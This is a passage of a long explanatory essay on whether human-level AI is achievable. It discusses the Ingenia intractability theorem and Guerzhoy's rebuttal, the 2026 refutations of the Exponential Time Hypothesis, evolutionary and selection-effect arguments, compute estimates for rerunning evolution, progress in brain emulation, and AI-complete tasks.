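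The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. The contradiction requires this assumption because Hirahara's reduction and the procedure above both use random choices. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists accept both, so questioning it would be a weak objection to the theorem.

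### The claim that present systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations, as rigorous tests will reveal. They also argue that engineers could not build the mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

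They also write that existing systems fail even the weak standard in the theorem, which is hard to believe. If the situation is the first half of a sentence and the behaviour is the next word, a random pick from a 50,000-word dictionary would seldom fit, and the suggestions on a phone keyboard fit far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that such situations are too simple, because the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. But it does not establish how complex they must be before the difficulty becomes serious, and every situation a person has faced had limited complexity.

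Van Rooij and Guest have since held to their conclusion. In the 2025 preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". The version published in a psychology journal in June 2026 kept the remark about the sun, but changed "possibly" to "realistically" and limited the claim to reliable "domain-general" approximation. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about the article, van Rooij said that even with astronomical resources technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

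### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

In step 2 of the proof, a method for learning human behaviour receives data unrelated to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the method might work on the human data and fail on the artificial data. Van Rooij and colleagues use D in their introduction for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in their formal proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time.

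The proof holds if M has to work on every such distribution, but it then concerns the ability to learn almost any pattern that a computer can generate, which no engineer needs. Computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that it is very hard to recover, can generate data of this kind. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such data. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and most sentences follow a grammar.

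Guerzhoy tries to show that the proof must contain an error by applying it to image recognition. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so every step still follows if one replaces each mention of human behaviour with "the correct label for an ImageNet photograph". The same reasoning would then make it intractable to learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but researchers trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

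Guerzhoy has a simpler example, in which the task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would make this task intractable too, even though it remains easy however large the images become. The example avoids a reply that a defender might make about ImageNet, that its photographs have a limited size while the theorem is about unlimited growth.

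The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst cases are. SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, allows any number of alternatives in each condition and is NP-hard. But SAT problems with only two alternatives in every condition, called 2-SAT problems, are easy. The condition "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, so a program can try a value for one variable, follow the consequences, and switch to the other value if it meets a contradiction. It never has to search through all the combinations.

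Even problems without such structure are often manageable. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, note that programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, though they still fail on some real instances. One would have to study human behaviour to know whether it belongs with the manageable cases or the hard ones.

The objection also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Van Rooij and colleagues simplified the task by providing perfect data and setting a weak standard of success, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. They did not show that the task is easier overall, so the theorem does not establish a minimum difficulty for building human-like AI.

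Guerzhoy's rebuttal came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### What a repaired proof would have to show

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Van Rooij's group is right to object when someone presents it as a certainty. But people can forecast that engineers will probably succeed without having a proof, just as they can forecast that chemists will find a better battery.

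A working proof would first need mathematical definitions of "human-like" and of the distribution of human behaviour. Without them, a hard problem can't be translated into anything exact. The proof would then have to show that the hard problem occurs within human behaviour.

One possible route starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including very complicated ones if they have pen and paper. Perhaps human behaviour then includes the outputs of functions that no machine can learn from examples. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this. It is not obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than only known ones and similar ones. If the data include the working on paper, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data leave it out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For instance, no machine could learn to predict messages that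 a person encrypts with a secret random key, but people can't predict them either, so failing at this would not put a machine below human level.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. No method is best on every possible problem, so a successful one needs biases that suit its task. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to natural images. Researchers may never find equally suitable biases for human behaviour in general, but nobody has proved that they can't. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language, which would have been extraordinary luck if the problem were intractable.

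Even a repaired proof might not rule out human-level machine intelligence. In the AI-by-Learning problem, a program succeeds by doing what people do, so a correct answer that no person would give counts as a failure. But a machine can match people's abilities without imitating them, and its developers can train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. To rule out such a machine, the proof would have to cover any way of learning to perform tasks well, not only learning to imitate people.

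### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems changed part of the theory behind such arguments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some constant a greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(an) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). At almost the same time, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a separate refutation discovered by an internal Claude model. That result also has a computer-checked proof in the Lean language.

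The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The square root of n is one example, though it is not the exponent in either result. With 10,000 variables, 2ⁿ has more than 3,000 digits, while 2^√n is 2¹⁰⁰, which has only 31 digits but is still far larger than n³, or 10¹².

The refutation therefore leaves P versus NP open. ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because it required 3-SAT to take exponential time, while P ≠ NP requires only more than polynomial time. The Ingenia theorem assumes only that NP is not contained in BPP, so the refutation does not affect its formal statement.

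The theorem's implications for running time are now less clear. NP-hardness never guaranteed exponential growth, and ETH no longer supports that conclusion. Some running times that are not polynomial are still manageable at realistic problem sizes. For example, a method that took n^(log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, would need about nine billion steps for a problem of size 1,000, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. Perfect-vs-Chance could still take far longer, since some NP-hard problems are harder than 3-SAT. But calling the problem "intractable" is not enough to justify van Rooij and Guest's comparison with the lifetime of the sun.

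The new algorithms do not make it easier to build AI either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. A method can thus be much faster in theory without being faster on any problem that people will ever meet. This is a reason for caution about the Ingenia theorem, which also concerns what happens as problems grow without limit.

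How the refutations were found is more relevant to what machines can learn. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is an NP-hard problem, and it is the kind of deduction that Rabin expected to hold AI back. Trained models found these proofs anyway, since they needed only a method that worked on the problem at hand, not a fast way to find every proof. Some months earlier, the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) had argued that AI and other advances in computing were already delivering most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while the mathematical question remained unsettled.

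## What the existence of human brains shows about the difficulty

Guerzhoy's point that physical processes have already produced beings with human-level language is a short form of an old argument. Human brains consist of ordinary matter, and no engineer designed them, so they are an existence proof that a physical system can have general intelligence. It is less clear what we can infer from them about the difficulty of building another mind, because something can exist and still be extremely hard to make.

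### The evolutionary argument

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, used the history of life as evidence that engineers would succeed. He observed that evolution tries large numbers of possibilities and keeps the best. Engineers do this too, but they can also exchange ideas and predict how simple designs will turn out. He concluded that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and aircraft far outperformed these animals within a few decades of the first aeroplanes.

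Moravec also argued that AI programs performed poorly in the 1970s because computers were too slow, writing that "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated that the human visual system processes ten images a second and applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each one, for a total of 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought engineers could close a gap of about that size in ten years.

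John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), his notes on a related paper by Moravec, he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He suspected that existing computers would be fast enough if somebody knew how to program them.

The philosopher David Chalmers later put the evolutionary argument into premises. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states it:

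1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers concluded that people can probably produce human-level AI within centuries. He listed several possible objections. Evolution might have had help from a superior intelligence, relied on a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. Few scientists would argue that evolution had outside help. Luck is a more serious possibility, because people could not easily tell whether evolution had been lucky.

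### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. Both start from the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, so that it happens on most planets with life.

The argument from problem difficulty then adds two more:

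3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead assumes that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant selection that took place during evolution. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a design, keeps those that score best on some test, and varies them again. With fast enough computers, engineers could use such a program to obtain human-level intelligence without understanding how it works.

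Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4 but point out that premise 3 needs evidence of its own. Evolution had a billion years and enormous populations, and nothing in the history of life shows that a few thousand engineers can do as well in a few decades. Engineers' good record with other problems is a possible reason to believe they can, but someone confident enough in that record would not need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

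The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't depend on confidence in anyone's insight, and we can check its hardware premise with arithmetic. But like the other argument, it relies on premise 2, which is much less certain than it looks.

### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

Intelligent beings who study their planet's past will find that evolution produced intelligence there, whether this happens on most planets with life or almost none. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case they call Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare, and so hard to reach by small improvements, that human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even in that case, some inhabitants of those few planets would conclude from the only planetary history they know well that intelligence can't have been very hard to evolve.

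This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. People who interview only lottery winners will hear only about winning tickets. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that human existence may have depended on, including an unusually stable star, a stabilising moon and an unlikely chemical accident that produced cells. Every intelligent species would likewise find that its own history included whatever luck intelligence requires.

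If Hard Intelligence is true, both arguments fail. Evolution's success would give engineers no reason for optimism, and anyone hoping to repeat it on a computer would have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets to have a reasonable chance of succeeding once.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two approaches using a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

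Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Here the group is everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, while if it landed tails, the probability was 10 in 1,000. Seeing that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

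Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely. Seeing a low number then favours heads by the same factor, which makes heads and tails equally likely.

| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing a low number |
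|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two rules differ far more when applied to evolution. Under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the reference class, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Human existence alone is therefore not evidence for either.

This neutrality depends on observers existing even if Hard Intelligence is true. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable universe probably contains no more than 10²⁴ planets. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet, the expected number of civilisations among them is 10⁻⁹⁷⁶. If the observable universe were all there is, human existence would be overwhelming evidence against such long odds. The selection effect is strong only if the whole universe is vastly larger, as some cosmological theories imply.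 Even in a small universe, though, odds of 1 in 10²⁰ would leave some observers, and the selection effect could still mislead them.

Under SIA, Hard Intelligence is almost certainly false. Someone who started out thinking that easy and hard evolution of intelligence were equally likely would end up considering easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it produces that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

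SIA rules out any difficulty large enough to matter to this argument, but it does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence appeared quickly and everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves, as people do, on an old planet with no sign of aliens.

Few people would want to rely on the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) here, because it implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world from so little evidence. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

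### Octopuses, crows and elephants

That evidence has to come from outside the human line of descent. Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved everything intelligence requires, but distantly related species may not have evolved the same abilities. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like Earth. Humans could have existed without echolocation, so finding it in bats and dolphins makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower. For the same reason, *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* suggests looking at what octopuses have evolved since their lineage split from ours.

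The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. From that start, octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Moravec described a film in which an octopus found a lobster sealed in a fishbowl with a cork. After several failed attempts, it wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without being trained to, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

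Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. Here it suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use did not require extraordinary luck. Sarma and colleagues describe the evidence from these animals as unbiased. That is true of whatever evolved after the lines split, but all these animals inherited the same early nervous system and live on the same planet. If the common ancestor had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible, every line would have shared that luck. Eyes, which evolved separately in many groups, show a similar shared inheritance. They differ greatly in structure, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

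No animal outside the human line has evolved human-level intelligence, which may mean that the last stretch of evolving it is very hard. Or the first species to get there may usually prevent others from following, as humans may have done by becoming the dominant toolmaker and driving many other species to extinction. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could not be developed further. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a brain to a chess program, which beats people at chess but is a poor starting point for anything else.

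### What the timing of evolution adds

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that most planets like Earth run out of time before intelligence evolves. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. Biologists don't know how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, but it would be a coincidence if the usual time were close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, people would probably have appeared far earlier, so Carter concluded that it is much longer.

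The same dates limit how many improbable steps there could have been. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If intelligence needs n hard steps, one after another, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at all within a habitable period t₀, the share that have already succeeded by time t is therefore

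(t/t₀)ⁿ

Earth had used about 80% of its habitable period when people appeared. If that took seven hard steps, each a lucky leap, then 0.8⁷ or about 21% of the planets that succeeded would do so this early. With 20 steps, the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. This makes a history with hundreds of hard steps very unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson used a model of this kind to argue that there were probably only a few.

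However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Hanson imagined people trying to open five locks by trial and error within an hour, with only the successes reported. In the successful attempts, the hardest locks each take around a quarter of an hour to open, even if one would normally take a million years. A single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would therefore fit Earth's timetable as well as one with odds of 1 in 100.

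How much evolution's hard steps matter to engineers depends on when they occurred. A few such steps spread over more than four billion years would be hundreds of millions of years apart, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes extreme luck unlikely in much of the earlier period, back to the first nervous systems. Any extraordinary luck probably came before that, for instance in the origin of life or of complex cells, neither of which engineers have to recreate. The neuron is a possible exception because it may rely on a mechanism that evolved only through great luck, although computer models of single neurons already predict their behaviour quite well.

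Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. That seems right for premise 2, but the argument is weaker than Moravec's comparison with flight suggests, because flight evolved several times, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved once, in the only species that could ask about it.

### The computing power needed to rerun evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. In estimating how much is needed, Shulman and Bostrom count only the work of simulating nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵.

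To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time. This is equivalent to running 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The computing power required depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The table applies Shulman and Bostrom's per-neuron figures to evolution and to a single human brain, which has a little under 10¹¹ neurons.

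| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | One human brain | Evolution in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Each neuron divided into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range for evolution as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their figures per neuron, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher than they state. This affects their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, computers would become 10¹⁵ times faster in a century, just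 enough to reach 10³¹. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190, so their conclusion is correct once the lower figure is fixed.

The estimates in the column for a single brain span ten orders of magnitude, a range as wide as the gap that worried the pessimists at Vinge's 1992 workshop. They also provide a test of the dispute between Moravec and McCarthy. If very simple neurons are adequate, the K computer had a hundred times the power of a human brain, yet nobody knew how to make it think like a person. On that assumption, McCarthy was right that fast hardware would not be enough without better ideas. But speed did matter, as Moravec had said it would, because the methods that later succeeded used enormous amounts of computation.

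Evolution's total is an estimate of the computation one wasteful method would need, and engineers could avoid much of the waste. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always proved fatal. Much of the selection was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and where animals died young, learning brought little advantage. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they could not tell which. However, their figures exclude the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Others have continued to use evolution as a benchmark. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) examine criticisms of an "evolution anchor", one of six biological estimates in a well-known forecast of the computing needed for transformative AI.

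### How current models compare

Training compute is measured in total operations, so comparing it with a speed requires converting the speed to a total. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so running at 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS for a year takes roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of the GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days:

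10⁵ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOPS × 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is several hundred trillion times less than the lowest estimate for evolution. The real speed and duration may have been quite different, but even if the result is a thousand times too low, the lowest estimate for evolution is still more than a hundred billion times higher.

AI companies have used budgets of roughly this size to train models that prove open mathematical theorems and do large amounts of professional programming. The models may lack other abilities, but their developers did not have to repeat a billion years of evolution to produce these. The difficulty of rerunning evolution is therefore no longer a good reason to think that advanced reasoning is out of reach.

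Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so their developers benefited from evolution's results without having to repeat its search. This probably explains much of the saving, but it does not make human-level intelligence harder to develop, since future developers will have the same text and more. Relying on this material would be a problem if human-level intelligence needed something that evolution put into brains and that people's writing, pictures and recordings do not convey. Developers might then need a more extensive search to find the missing part, though there is no reason to assume that they would have to search as wastefully as evolution did.

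### Copying a brain instead of inventing one

Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, would get around the selection effect completely. However lucky evolution was, billions of working human brains now exist, and an engineer who could copy one would not need similar luck. Chalmers sets out this argument in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
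2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

The first premise is weaker than the claim that the brain is an ordinary computer. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right about quantum processes in the brain, engineers could build a machine that uses them. To reject the premise, one would have to hold that something non-physical affects how people behave and that no one could reproduce its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

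The second premise is the doubtful one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style perfectly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the actual memory or report that there was none.

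Emulating a brain takes three stages. Researchers first scan the brain, currently by preserving a dead one chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing these with an electron microscope. They then interpret the images by tracing each neuron from slice to slice to map all the connections in the nervous system (the connectome), and by working out how those connections behave, ideally using recordings made while the animal was alive. Finally, they simulate the resulting network on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body. For small animals, scanning and simulating have gone well, but interpreting has turned out to be much harder.

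### The worm

Researchers published the first connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons takes very little of a modern computer's power, yet forty years later nobody has an emulation that reproduces its full range of behaviour.

The models have improved, though. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that could crawl, but signals ran only from its neurons to its body. In 2024, a model called BAAIWorm added sensory feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags through a virtual environment towards an attractive chemical. But besides using the connectome, its makers adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

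The connectome shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or inhibits it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their direct connections. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

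Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their connections, and both still live normally. A model must therefore capture something these different networks have in common, and no one has yet worked out what that is.

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn from recordings of neural activity. Researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could then predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to around two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data. Recording enough is also difficult, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time while telling each one apart. The best results cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish.

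### The fly

In 2024, researchers published a model of an adult fruit fly's brain based on its connectome, a map of about 140,000 neurons and the roughly 50 million connections between them. They used very simple model neurons and inferred from microscope images which connections excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted parts of how the fly's brain controls feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about behaviour, at least for fairly fixed responses.

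In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds. The software turns events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updates the brain model, reads the output of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body, and moves the virtual body accordingly. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

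The brain model does less of this than the video suggests. It influences when the fly turns, advances, grooms or feeds, but separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs when it walks. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, but the Eon team used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The company acknowledges these limits and describes the activity of the visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", because that activity has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the model.

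An experiment two weeks later showed why lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, researchers connected a neural network based on a worm's connectome to the virtual body of a fly, and the network could control the body. A worm has no legs and its brain never evolved to walk, so a virtual fly's convincing walk does not show that the model controlling it works like a fly's brain. Better tests would check whether a model predicts what a real fly does when experimenters silence a particular neuron, or how its behaviour changes after it learns something.

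Copying only the brain may also not be enough. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including how it connects with the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that much of the control of behavior lies in local circuits spread through the body, which coordinate with one another. Anyone who models only the brain has to invent a substitute for these circuits, as Eon did for walking.

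### The mouse and the human brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Simulations have reached a much larger scale. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. No one has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex in full detail, so the simulation can't be a copy of any individual mouse's cortex. It shows that computers can run a network of this size, but the network might still differ from a real mouse's cortex in ways that matter.

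The largest detailed sample of the human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

Mapping whole mammal brains was recently far too expensive, but costs have been falling quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would require $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons, or about $100–300 per neuron (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). Better AI tracing has since reduced the need for correction. Zanichelli and colleagues report that for volumes of about a cubic millimetre, correction now costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall to around half a billion dollars.

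*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. The roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion at $1 each, which a large government could afford, but $8.6 trillion at $100 each. The $1 figure is a projection, and the cheapest results so far come from small animals, whose neurons are simpler to trace. The images of a human brain would also fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

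Hardware for running the copy looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, well within the power of the clusters that companies use to train AI models. It would also need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, enough to fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest GPUs available in 2025, and these chips would have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with one another. Human neurons may well need more, and if molecular details inside each neuron turn out to matter, the requirement could rise by several orders of magnitude.

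The most serious obstacle to emulating a human brain is measuring how its neurons behave, because researchers have to record a living brain while it works, whereas they can slice a dead one as slowly as they like. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording all of them. Researchers would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying it to mammals. This may not work, since a worm's neurons differ considerably from a mammal's. It has also hardly been tried on a large scale, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The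 slow progress since 1986 is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded effort could achieve, but it does show that a complete wiring diagram, which once looked like most of the work, is only an early step.

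## What success at one task shows about general ability

Most AI developers don't try to copy a brain. They build systems that perform tasks, and each success raises the question of how much closer it brings human-level machine intelligence. Enthusiasts have often reasoned like this:

1. People need general intelligence to perform a certain task.
2. A machine now performs that task.
3. So the machine has general intelligence, or is close to having it.

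The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise applies only to people, and a machine may do the task in a way that no person could. Sceptics have often made the reverse inference, that machines will always fail at something because they have failed at it for decades. The histories of chess, translation and common sense are a good test of both inferences.

### AI-complete tasks

The enthusiasts' inference would be sound for a task that no machine could perform without general intelligence. Researchers call such a task AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes a 1991 glossary of programmers' slang that gives two examples, human-level vision and human-level use of language. Language might qualify because, according to Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge,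 so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.

Yampolskiy tries to define the idea exactly. He imagines a "human oracle" that can solve any problem that at least one person can solve. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a quick procedure can translate every other problem the oracle can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine in writing and decides whether it is a person, meets this definition because the judge may ask anything. Chess doesn't meet it because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode most questions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, enough to encode about 30 typed characters.

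The definition of "AI-complete" applies to a whole task, but people only see a machine perform part of one. Yampolskiy argues that programming is at least as hard as any AI-complete problem, since a customer could ask for a program that replies to any remark as a person would. AI models now do a large amount of professional programming, but this does not prove they could meet every such request. Outside formal definitions like Yampolskiy's, calling a task AI-complete is a conjecture about every possible method of doing it.

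### The first-step fallacy and the AI effect

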